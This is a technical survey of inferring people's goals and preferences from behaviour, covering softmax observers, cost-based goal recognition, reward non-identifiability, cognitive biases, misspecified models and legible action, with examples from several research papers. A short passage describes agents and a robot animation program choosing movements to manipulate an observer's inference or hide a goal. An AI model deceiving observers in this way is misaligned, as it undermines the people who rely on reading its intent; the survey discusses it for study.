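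### Start and current position

In the corridor, the log-odds are 2β times the agent's distance east of its starting point. An agent that has gone straight there and one that has wandered back and forth give the observer the same belief. Masters and Sardina (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, show that something similar holds on any map if the observer uses a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference. For each goal *g*, this version takes the cost of the cheapest route through all the places where the observer has seen the agent, and subtracts the cost of the cheapest route overall:

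$$\Delta_g = \big[\text{cost of the path so far} + c(n,g)\big] - c(s,g)$$

Here *s* is the start, *n* is the agent's latest position and *c* is the lowest cost of travelling between two points. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so if all goals have equal priors, the observer can rank them by $c(n,g) - c(s,g)$ alone. The most probable goal is the one with the smallest difference, meaning the one whose remaining cost has dropped most since the start.

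In tests on 990 problems adapted from standard video-game maps, the short and full formulas always ranked the same goal first, and the short one cut computing time by more than half. They usually gave different probabilities, though the average difference in one set of tests was only 0.02 to 0.04. The probabilities differ because Ramírez and Geffner's formula for turning costs into probabilities is not a pure exponential, so adding a constant to every cost difference changes the probabilities but not their order.

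With the whole-route version of the softmax rule, the cancellation is exact for the probabilities too. The probability of a path so far is the exponential of its total reward plus the change in the value $V$ from the start to the current position. The reward so far is again the same for every goal, so only the change in value affects the belief. But with the step-by-step softmax on the open grid, the observer's belief in A was 0.26 or 0.18 when the agent reached (1,1), depending on which of two equally short paths the agent had taken.

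*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) applies the idea to airport surveillance. A traveller may cross the terminal several times to buy a paper, get coffee and find a toilet. To rank the gates, the observer needs to know only which door the traveller came in by and where they are now, regardless of these detours. Security staff can work out the rankings for every location before anyone arrives.

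They also define a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable. When costs are the same in both directions, an agent within distance *r* of goal *g* must be at least $c(g,g') - r$ from a rival $g'$, so *g* is ahead whenever

$$r < \tfrac{1}{2}\big[c(g,g') + c(s,g) - c(s,g')\big]$$

On the open grid, this gives a radius of 2 around A and 3 around B. The square (2,0) lies on both boundaries, which is where the two goals tie.

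The most probable goal may still be too improbable to act on. If 20 gates are almost tied, the leader may have a probability of 6%. An observer that ignores the path also can't tell a direct walk from a wasteful one, so it can't estimate β or notice that no listed goal explains the behaviour well. And the result assumes that only location changes. A traveller who has just bought a ticket to Rome is in the same place as before, but their goal is much clearer. Masters and Sardina restrict their study to navigation, though they say the work may apply in other areas of planning.

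### When certainty never comes

Intent is easier to infer when the candidates are a short list of distinct goals. As long as the divergence between the actions predicted by the true goal and those predicted by a wrong one stays above zero, the odds against the wrong goal grow exponentially with the number of steps. Inferring a whole reward function is harder because there are always wrong answers very close to the right one that predict almost the same behaviour.

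Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They prove that the squared error in the inferred weights is inversely proportional to the number of trajectories, so halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories. They also prove that no method can do much better when each action has only one possible outcome and the agent follows the assumed rule. Their measure of error gives little weight to differences in reward that hardly affect behaviour.

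Some differences in reward do not affect behaviour at all. For those the divergence is zero in every state, and the observer's relative belief in the two rewards stays at the prior however long it watches. Van der Laan and colleagues give the complete set of such rewards for a softmax agent with a known β. If *r* is one reward that explains the behaviour, the others are

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\big]$$

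where *c* is any function of the state, *s′* is the next state, and γ is now the discount factor, the amount by which the agent shrinks rewards for each step of delay. The change raises the long-run value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, *c(s)*. The softmax depends only on differences between action values, so the probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and one agent has no interest in a café. A second agent gets 9 for entering it, loses 1 for every step it stays and loses 10 when it leaves. If the second agent leaves one step after entering, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9, so the visit has a total value of zero. Longer visits also have a total value of zero. The two agents therefore behave identically, although most people would say that only one of them likes going to cafés.

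An extreme case is the reward log *P(a | s)*, the logarithm of the observed action probabilities. It fits the behaviour perfectly, and describes an agent that simply likes doing whatever it does. Analysts usually choose among rewards that fit equally well by convention, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. This gives a unique answer, but the answer may be wrong if the assumption behind the convention is false.

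Van der Laan and colleagues show that how much better one way of behaving is than another in the same environment doesn't depend on which of these rewards is used. So an observer that only wants to know which of two plans would suit the agent better doesn't need to identify the true reward.

A new environment can separate rewards that no amount of observation could distinguish in the old one, because the last term in the formula depends on where each action leads. Suppose the café door starts to jam, so that half of all attempts to enter fail, and the second agent gets its 9 for pushing the door whether or not it opens. It now incurs the penalty for leaving only half the time, so it gains by pushing the door repeatedly. The first agent still has no reason to do so.

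### Asking instead of watching

If the agent is willing to help, the observer can ask. Suppose a person in the corridor answers correctly 99 times in 100 when asked which end they want. One answer provides as much evidence on average as three steps at β = 1, or 37 steps at β = 0.25. Asking can also reveal what no amount of walking would, such as which of two goals in a row the person wants. But asking interrupts the person, and someone who wants to hide their goal can lie.

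*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that works out when a question is worth interrupting the user. It uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to weigh each possibility. For a possible question, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how well it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting at once.

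Suppose an assistant believes that someone wants coffee with probability 0.8 and tea with probability 0.2, and that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Making coffee now has an expected value of 0.8, while asking first guarantees the right drink, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 0.2. If the next step is to boil water, which both drinks need, asking has no value yet. If the person can exchange a wrong drink for the right one at a loss of 0.1, making coffee now is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, so the assistant should ask only if asking reduces the value by less than 0.02. An assistant that asks whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold would treat all three situations alike.

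Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. When the assistant had only one chance to answer, methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. In the tests with a smaller model, every other method then needed more clarification in total than REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models asked few questions, and generally even fewer when given more time to think.

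In a second test, an assistant prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so its advantage can't come only from choosing when to ask. Its explicit list of what the user might want probably helped it use the answers.

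REVOIR considers only one question at a time, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one. Both tests also used simulated users, and real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience sooner.

### How much language models gain from more evidence

More observations help only if the observer uses them. Gusmão and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by giving language models the rules of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, then asking for the probability of each goal. The problems involved block stacking, campus activities, truck deliveries and dockyard robots, and had 14 or 15 possible goals on average. The table shows how often the true goal was among those that each method ranked highest. The baseline is the landmark method, which counts how many of a goal's necessary actions have occurred.

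| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. Qwen often gave no usable answer. GPT-OSS, a small model with public weights, did nearly as well as the landmark method when given most of the actions.

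The first row makes the language models look better than they are, because they tied many goals for first place. With 10% of the actions observed, GPT-OSS had about five goals tied for first on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. If a correct answer counts for less when more goals are tied, GPT-OSS scores 28% and the landmark method 39%. Ties also explain why GPT-5.4 seems to get worse between 10% and 30% of the actions. Its number of top-ranked goals fell from 4.6 to 2.0, and its score on the stricter measure rose from 15% to 22%.

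The gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 may reflect effort more than ability. GPT-OSS wrote between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, most of it reasoning before the answer, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200. The prompt also required the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had to give scores before working anything out.

The percentages are also weak evidence of how early a goal becomes clear, because the actions were sampled at random from the whole plan. A random tenth of the actions may include the last one, which often reveals the goal, while a monitor watching from the start would have only the first tenth.

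## What goes wrong when a person's errors are not random?

The update treats an agent's mistakes as independent of one another. When they share a cause, such as a weakness for sweet things, the observer counts its effect as new evidence at every step, and more observations can make the observer almost certain of the wrong goal.

### One weakness, counted every day

Suppose a woman would rather have lunch at a vegetarian café, but she passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in on 70% of days. The observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer the café or doughnuts. It sets β to 1 and assumes that her favourite is worth 2 more than the alternative, so it expects her to choose her favourite on 88% of days. Each doughnut lunch adds 2 to the log-odds that she prefers doughnuts, and each café lunch subtracts 2. On average, the log-odds rise by 0.8 a day.

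Now suppose another observer allows for temptation. It assumes that one in ten people who prefer the café have a weakness that makes them choose doughnuts on 70% of days. Its other assumptions are the same.

| Lunches seen | Doughnut lunches | Belief that she prefers doughnuts, softmax only | Same belief, temptation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 99.97% | 76% |
| 20 | 14 | over 99.99% | 50% |
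| 100 | 70 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

If she prefers the café, the softmax-only observer has to treat the seven doughnut lunches as seven separate accidents, each with a probability of 12%. The observer that allows for temptation needs only one unlikely assumption, that she is weak to temptation, and counts its improbability once. The café lunches are then evidence that she prefers the café, because someone who preferred doughnuts would go to the café on 12% of days, not 30%.

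### Where the posterior settles

When no hypothesis on the list is true and the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real behaviour. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) is the classic treatment. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a version for much larger families of hypotheses in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*.

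In the lunch example, the woman actually chooses doughnuts 70% of the time and the café 30%. The divergence of these choices from the predictions is 0.12 for someone who prefers doughnuts (88% and 12%) and 0.92 for someone who prefers the café (12% and 88%). The posterior therefore converges on a preference for doughnuts, and the log-odds of that preference rise by the difference, 0.80, each day.

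The posterior doesn't show how badly the winning hypothesis fits, just as it doesn't when a goal is missing from the list. After 100 lunches the observer is sure that she prefers doughnuts, but she went to the café 30 times, and someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone about 12 times. An observer that compared its predictions with the record would notice the misfit.

The posterior may also never converge. Berk gives an example of this, which can happen when several hypotheses fit equally badly. If the woman gave in on exactly half of all days, the log-odds would wander up and down in steps of 2, with no tendency to return to zero. After 100 lunches, there would be a 92% chance that the observer was at least 98% sure of one preference or the other, and luck alone would decide which. A later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gives conditions under which the posterior converges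 to a single point even though the model is wrong.

A systematic error can also be harmless. If the woman gave in on 40% of days, the café would fit her behaviour better and the observer would reach the right answer, though with more confidence at each stage than the evidence justified. A bias misleads the observer in the long run only when it makes the behaviour fit another goal on the list better than the true one.

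### Common biases and the conclusions they invite

| Departure from the softmax rule | Example | What a softmax observer tends to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Takes a small reward nearby without looking far enough ahead to see a bigger one | The bigger reward is worth little to them |
| Time inconsistency | Sets out for the café and gives in to doughnuts on the way | They prefer doughnuts, or they are erratic |
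| False belief | Walks to a noodle shop that has closed, then eats next door | They like the place next door best |
| Distorted sense of risk | Takes an icy short cut, sure of not slipping | They don't much mind falling |
| Habit | Turns towards the office on a Saturday, meaning to go to the park | They are going to the office |
| Slip | Spells "paer" while trying to spell "pear" | They want a different word |

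Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe many such biases as changes to one equation. An ideal planner gives each state the value

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where γ is the discount factor. A short-sighted person uses a γ that is too low, or plans only a few steps ahead. In one small gridworld, a large reward lies on the far side of a hole in the ice and a smaller one is close by. A planner that looks four steps ahead or fewer can't see the large reward and heads for the small one. An observer that assumes softmax choices infers that the two rewards must be nearly equal.

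Other biases distort how people judge probabilities. People often overestimate their control over chance events, and Chan and colleagues model this by raising each probability to a power *n* and rescaling. If *n* is 2, a person treats a 20% chance of slipping on an icy shortcut as a 6% chance. If the shortcut saves one minute, someone who judged the risk correctly would take it only if falling was no worse than losing five minutes, while the overconfident person would take it even if falling was as bad as losing 17. An observer that sees the overconfident person take the shortcut and assumes they know the risk will underestimate how much they want to avoid falling.

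A person may also perceive rewards unevenly. In Chan and colleagues' model, adapted from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on risky choice, a gain of *r* feels like log(1 + *r*), and losses count for more or less than gains of the same size. A gain of 100 then feels only about twice as good as a gain of 10. An observer that assumes the person's choices reflect the actual rewards will conclude that the larger reward is only about twice the smaller one.

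Errors of habit can occur without any misjudgement. A driver who turns towards the office on a Saturday has started a familiar routine, and every later turn is part of the same lapse. But the observer counts each turn as separate evidence that the driver wants to go to the office.

### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) include two kinds of non-random error in the observer's model. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

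One model of temptation uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. With *k* at 1 per day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

The same thing can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose a café meal is worth 10 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 6, and *k* is 1 per step. When the doughnut shop is five steps away and the café is seven, the doughnut has a discounted value of 6/6 = 1 and the café meal has 10/8 = 1.25, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 6 and that of the café meal, still two steps away, is 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in for the doughnut.

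Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she plans as if her later self will share her present priorities. Beth, a *sophisticated* agent, has the same tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both still choose by the softmax rule, but apply it to these discounted values. The observer puts a prior on the agent's tastes, its beliefs about which places are open, its discount rate *k*, its noise level and its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), and updates all of them together.

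An ordinary softmax observer cannot make sense of either route. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to Alice's starting point, so her route was wasteful whether she wanted a doughnut or the café, and the observer can only attribute it to noise. The fuller model allows a second explanation, that Alice is naive and prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Beth's detour has several explanations. If she passed a noodle shop that was closed, she may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

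People find these explanations natural. Evans and colleagues showed one of the two routes to 120 people who had already watched the agent go to the café twice and knew that it had accurate information. These people rated explanations based on temptation highest. Another 71 people saw a route without this background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation requires the values of the café and the doughnut to fall within a narrow range.

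In the last experiment, the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. The 54% is too close to an even split to show that people lean towards the café, but it does show that many of them don't just count visits, since the doughnut shop had twice as many. As in the maze experiments, the model was compared only with human opinion.

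### Slips in goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) extends SIPS, the observer model in which the agent plans only a little way ahead, with two more kinds of mistake that are unrelated to taste or temptation. At any step, the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, and it may carry out an action it didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

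In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words and has so far produced "paer". People who watched this concluded at once that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax observer put more probability on "reap", because it measures the distance to each word in blocks moved, and "reap" takes fewer moves from "paer". It does not account for the possibility that "paer" is a misspelling.

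Alanqary and colleagues compared their model with human judgments on 16 block-stacking sequences and 16 paths through the maze with doors, keys and gems. After exclusions, 27 people judged the blocks and 18 judged the mazes. The full model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments at 0.86 for the blocks and 0.87 for the mazes. These correlations were higher than those for the softmax observer and for versions of the model that left out one kind of mistake.

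The comparison is fairer to the softmax observer than the earlier pilot study with SIPS, because every step now had a fixed penalty and the researchers fitted β to the human data. In the mazes the best β was 0.125, the lowest of the six values they tried, so a lower one might have fitted better. The researchers also wrote the sequences to contain the three kinds of mistake that their own model accounts for, which favours that model.

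The softmax observer did well when mistakes were brief. It matched people slightly better than the full model on mazes where the agent took a few false steps and corrected itself. It also did well on block sequences where a bad plan added only one or two moves, since a short detour looks much like a random error. It went wrong when a single mistake affected many later actions or made the goal impossible to reach.

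Participants did not have to identify a mistake to infer the agent's goal despite it. When the researchers asked about the last two sequences, participants noticed a mistake in 81% of the mazes and 70% of the block sequences that contained one, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time.

### Known biases can help the observer

Chan and colleagues tested whether a biased person's reward is harder to infer than a rational person's. They used simulations, where they knew the true reward and could choose the bias. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with a particular bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer that knew the bias computed the exact posterior over reward functions. The observer was scored by *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability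 it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior would score log 64, or 4.16.

With 30 steps, every bias except the uneven perception of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with a perfectly rational person. The observer did best with strongly optimistic people, then with people who treated all outcomes as almost equally likely, and then with people who followed the softmax rule with β at 10.

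Rational people's choices can be uninformative because they often do the same thing whatever the size of the reward. Suppose one option is worth a positive amount θ and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first, so the observer learns nothing more about θ. A person who follows the softmax rule with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% of the time if θ is 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can estimate θ from the error rate.

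A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. An observer who kept the prior would score log 4, or 1.386.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so watching them gave almost no information about that preference. Those who planned three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

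These results depend on the observer knowing the person's bias. When it instead assumed the softmax rule with β at 10, its predictions became much worse, and in some cases worse than if it had ignored the person's actions and kept its prior. Assuming the wrong model worsened predictions by far more than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

The high β probably causes part of that penalty, but Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β makes up for only some biases. Chan and colleagues also found that the observer doesn't need to know the exact bias. In many cases it did better than an observer that assumed softmax, even if it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon. Learning the type of bias from behaviour alone is a separate problem.

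### How large an error can a slightly wrong model cause?

No model of a person will be exactly right, and even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for a worst case. Suppose actions vary continuously, like the force on a lever. For any set of observed actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose true reward is at least half the maximum possible distance from the inferred one.

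This hypothetical person has an irrational preference for tiny ranges of force around exactly the actions in the data. The ranges are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but every action the observer has seen falls within them. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since the bias has to match the data set.

They also give a condition that rules this out. Write the reward as a list of numbers θ. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards everywhere as θ changes, by at least some amount *c*. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the reward that best fits the behaviour under the observer's model and $\theta^*$ the true one. With plenty of data,

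$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \ell(\tilde\theta)-\ell(\theta^*) \;\le\; D$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood of the behaviour if the reward is θ, and *D* is the divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions for the true reward. The left-hand inequality holds because $\ell$ peaks at $\tilde\theta$ and has downward curvature of at least *c*. The right-hand inequality holds because no prediction can score higher than the person's real action probabilities, which score exactly *D* higher than the model's prediction for the true reward. If *c* is 1 and *D* is 0.02, the inferred reward is at most 0.2 from the true one.

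The condition can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing someone go up therefore supports two separate ranges of θ, and a small change in behaviour could shift the best fit from one to the other.

They also bound *D* for particular biases. For someone who misjudges the odds, *D* is at most

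$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ the size of the misjudgement. This proves that the error vanishes as the bias does, but the numbers are too large to reassure anyone. With five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their gridworlds, the multiplier is 100,000.

The experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds with lava, a modest reward nearby and a larger one farther away, simulated people either underestimated the chance of being knocked off course or were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence, without jumps. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position.

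Ten people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed skilled piloting would probably infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer models that were part skilled pilot and part imitation. The observer's error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation. But these models were designed to move directly toward the correct one. Adding one bias at a time doesn't guarantee steady improvement, because correcting one error can expose another that the first had been cancelling out.

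One of the simulated biases was the inexperience of pilots who had not finished training. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They consider learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, and learners who gradually adopt the softmax rule. For each kind, they either prove that particular methods can infer the reward or show that no such guarantee is possible.

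### Which wrong assumptions are safe?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model do not change the conclusion. They assume unlimited data and an observer that considers every possible reward function.

- If the person follows the softmax rule but the observer has the wrong β, the inferred reward still ranks all ways of behaving correctly. No other error in the model of how the person chooses is safe by this standard.
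- If the observer only needs to know the best way of behaving, the softmax assumption tolerates much more. It works for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often.
- An observer that assumes perfect choices has no such tolerance.
- None of the standard models guarantees a correct result if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what the actions do.

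The lunch example fits the second point. A woman who gives in on 40% of days still chooses the café most often, so the observer infers the right preference but underestimates its strength. If she gives in on 70% of days, the observer infers the opposite preference.

This tolerance doesn't extend to an observer with a short list of goals and a fixed β. Suppose someone on the grid wants A but tends to drift north. From the starting square, they go east 40% of the time, north 30%, and west or south 15% each. East is both the best move and their most common one, so the theorem would cover this person. But if the observer watches many such first steps, it will settle on B, because the predictions for B (44% east and 44% north) fit better than those for A (71% and 10%). An observer free to choose any reward could find one that fits the drift exactly and still makes east the best move.

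The earlier café example illustrates the result about discounting. The agent gets 9 for entering a café, loses 1 for every step it stays and loses 10 when it leaves. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 might attribute this reward to a person with no interest in cafés, because at that discount factor the agent and the person would behave identically. If the person's discount factor is really 0.99, entering and then leaving is worth 9 − 9.9 = −0.9, and a program acting on the inferred reward would avoid cafés on the person's behalf. Multiplying all three numbers by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times as large, and the reward still fits the person's behavior perfectly, so even a tiny mistake about the discount factor can matter.

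*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the all-or-nothing test with a distance between rewards. The distance is at most 1, and it is 0 if two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what the actions do, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they regard as very large. They also prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the softmax, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost the same behaviour.

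This sounds much bleaker than Hong and colleagues' conclusion, but the two papers measure error differently. Skalse and Abate rescale all rewards to a standard size before comparing them. By that measure, a person who chooses the café 51% of the time and one who chooses it 49% of the time have opposite preferences, as far apart as two people's can be, although neither cares much where they eat. Hong and colleagues measure the plain distance between the rewards' parameters, which would be small here. Skalse and Abate object that such a small distance can hide a complete reversal of someone's preferences. The harm from a reversal depends on how the observer uses the inferred preference. A program that books one lunch will do little harm, but one that pursues the preference as hard as it can may do a lot.

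The bleak results also allow implausible rewards, such as one in which a café pays visitors to enter and fines them for leaving. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward remains among them. A short list of goals is a very strong restriction that excludes these odd rewards but may also leave out the person's true goal.

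### People who act for the observer

The softmax rule also assumes that the agent ignores whoever is watching. But a person who wants an observer to understand their goal often chooses actions that make it clear. Roboticists call such behaviour *legible*. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* defines the most legible plan as the one that makes the observer most certain of the true goal, and notes that legible plans are usually less efficient. Its review of earlier work describes robot arms that exaggerate their movement away from the object they are not reaching for. People who worked with such robots preferred them to ones that took the shortest path.

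On the grid, east and north are equally good first moves for an agent that wants B. East is ambiguous, so a helpful agent would go north. Suppose it does so nine times in ten and divides the remaining probability equally among the other moves, while an agent that wants A still follows the softmax rule.

| First step | Belief in A, softmax observer | Belief in A, observer that expects help |
|---|---|---|
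| North | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| East | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The larger difference is in the second row. A helpful agent that wanted B would have shown it by going north, so a single step east is nearly conclusive evidence against B. The softmax observer misses most of this information.

An observer that assumes noisy rationality can also take a demonstration too literally. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop may exaggerate the mug's path to show that it should stay away from the laptop. If the observer assumes this path is simply the one the teacher prefers, it will conclude that the mug must stay much farther from the laptop than necessary. If it also infers the rationality parameter β, it may instead settle on a low value, treating the deliberate exaggeration as error.

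Chandra and colleagues measured how strongly such performances affect people by showing 98 viewers animations of the robot and the walking cheese. When the robot simply acted on its wish to help, 6% of viewers on average said that it was helping. When a program chose the scene and the movements so that an inverse planner would infer that the robot was helping, 73% did.

They also animated a lamp-like figure dragging a box uphill, and had the program adjust the figure's movements to make a light box seem heavy. Nearly 96% of 35 viewers judged this box heavier than an identical one that the figure pulled normally, and 69% judged it heavier than a box that really weighed five times as much. The viewers didn't know the figure was miming, so they took its struggle for real effort. An agent that wants to hide its goal instead chooses actions that make the observer's inference worse, which also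 breaks the assumption that errors are random.

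## Can an agent's biases and goals be learned together?

In the lunch example, the observer that allowed for temptation knew in advance what the weakness was and how many people have it. Without that knowledge, it would have to use the same lunches to learn both what the woman wants and how her choices depart from that. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine both, even for an observer that knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

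### One choice, many explanations

One way to model an agent is to split it into a reward and a planner. The reward *R* measures how much the agent wants each outcome. The *planner* *p* maps any reward to a *policy*, the complete rule for what the agent does in each state, and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and irrationality. A planner and reward fit an agent with policy π if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner fits, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward is.

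Suppose a woman goes to the doughnut shop every day and never to the café. Suppose also that she prefers one to the other and that only four planners are possible.

| Planner | Goes to, if she prefers doughnuts | Goes to, if she prefers the café |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she prefers | Doughnut shop | Café |
| Picks what she doesn't prefer | Café | Doughnut shop |
| Always doughnuts | Doughnut shop | Doughnut shop |
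| Always café | Café | Café |

Four of the eight combinations predict what she does, two for each preference. An observer that started with equal belief in all eight would still assign each preference a 50% probability after the first lunch. A hundred more lunches would not change this, because all four remaining combinations predict every one of them.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is an average over planners:

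$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Without a prior over planners, the observer can't compute how likely the actions are under each goal. If the observer gives a prior probability of 70% to the planner that picks what she prefers and 10% to each of the others, its belief that she prefers doughnuts rises to 80%. The lunches are the same as before, so the change comes entirely from the prior. The softmax observer is an extreme case that puts all its prior belief on one planner.

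Less artificial cases have the same structure. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his manner, that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly when well informed.

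Because of this uncertainty, anyone who acts on Alice's behalf can do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward that fits the observed behaviour and under which the helper loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could. Booking the woman's lunch by coin toss loses exactly half as much, on average.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

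Scientists often choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that limit, because each adds only a few lines to such a program:

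- a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a perfect planner that looks one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes;
- a planner that always does the worst thing, with a penalty of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes.

A preference for short programs therefore cannot rule out these absurd pairs. It also cannot separate the intended pair from one in which the planner minimizes its reward and the reward's sign is flipped, because a program that searches for the lowest number is as short as one that searches for the highest. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the absurd pairs have efficient versions too.

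Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They reason that the intended pair contains information about which choices are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures.

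This part of the argument is weaker. Any description of human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates the behaviour might work by planning towards a reward. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, since each contains a program for the policy plus a few extra lines. This objection does not affect the mirror-image result.

### When prediction is not enough

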